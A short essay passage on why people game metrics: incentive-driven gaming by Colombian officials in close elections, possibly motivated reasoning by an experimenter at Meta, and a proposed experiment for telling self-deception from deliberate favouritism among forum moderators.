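Gaming seems to have different causes in different settings. In Colombia, the link with closely fought elections points to incentives, and training in statistics would not have stopped officials from copying answers. Analysts are harder to classify. The experimenter at Meta who wanted reasons to remove a date may have been deliberately gaming the result, or may have been looking for the kind of justification Kunda describes.

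To test its moderators, the forum could have its software privately ask a random half of them, before each threshold change, whether they would make the same change for someone they disliked. If those moderators then made fewer changes that favored their friends than the other half did, some of them had probably been deceiving themselves. If the question had no effect but a public log of changes did, the moderators had probably known they were favoring their friends.
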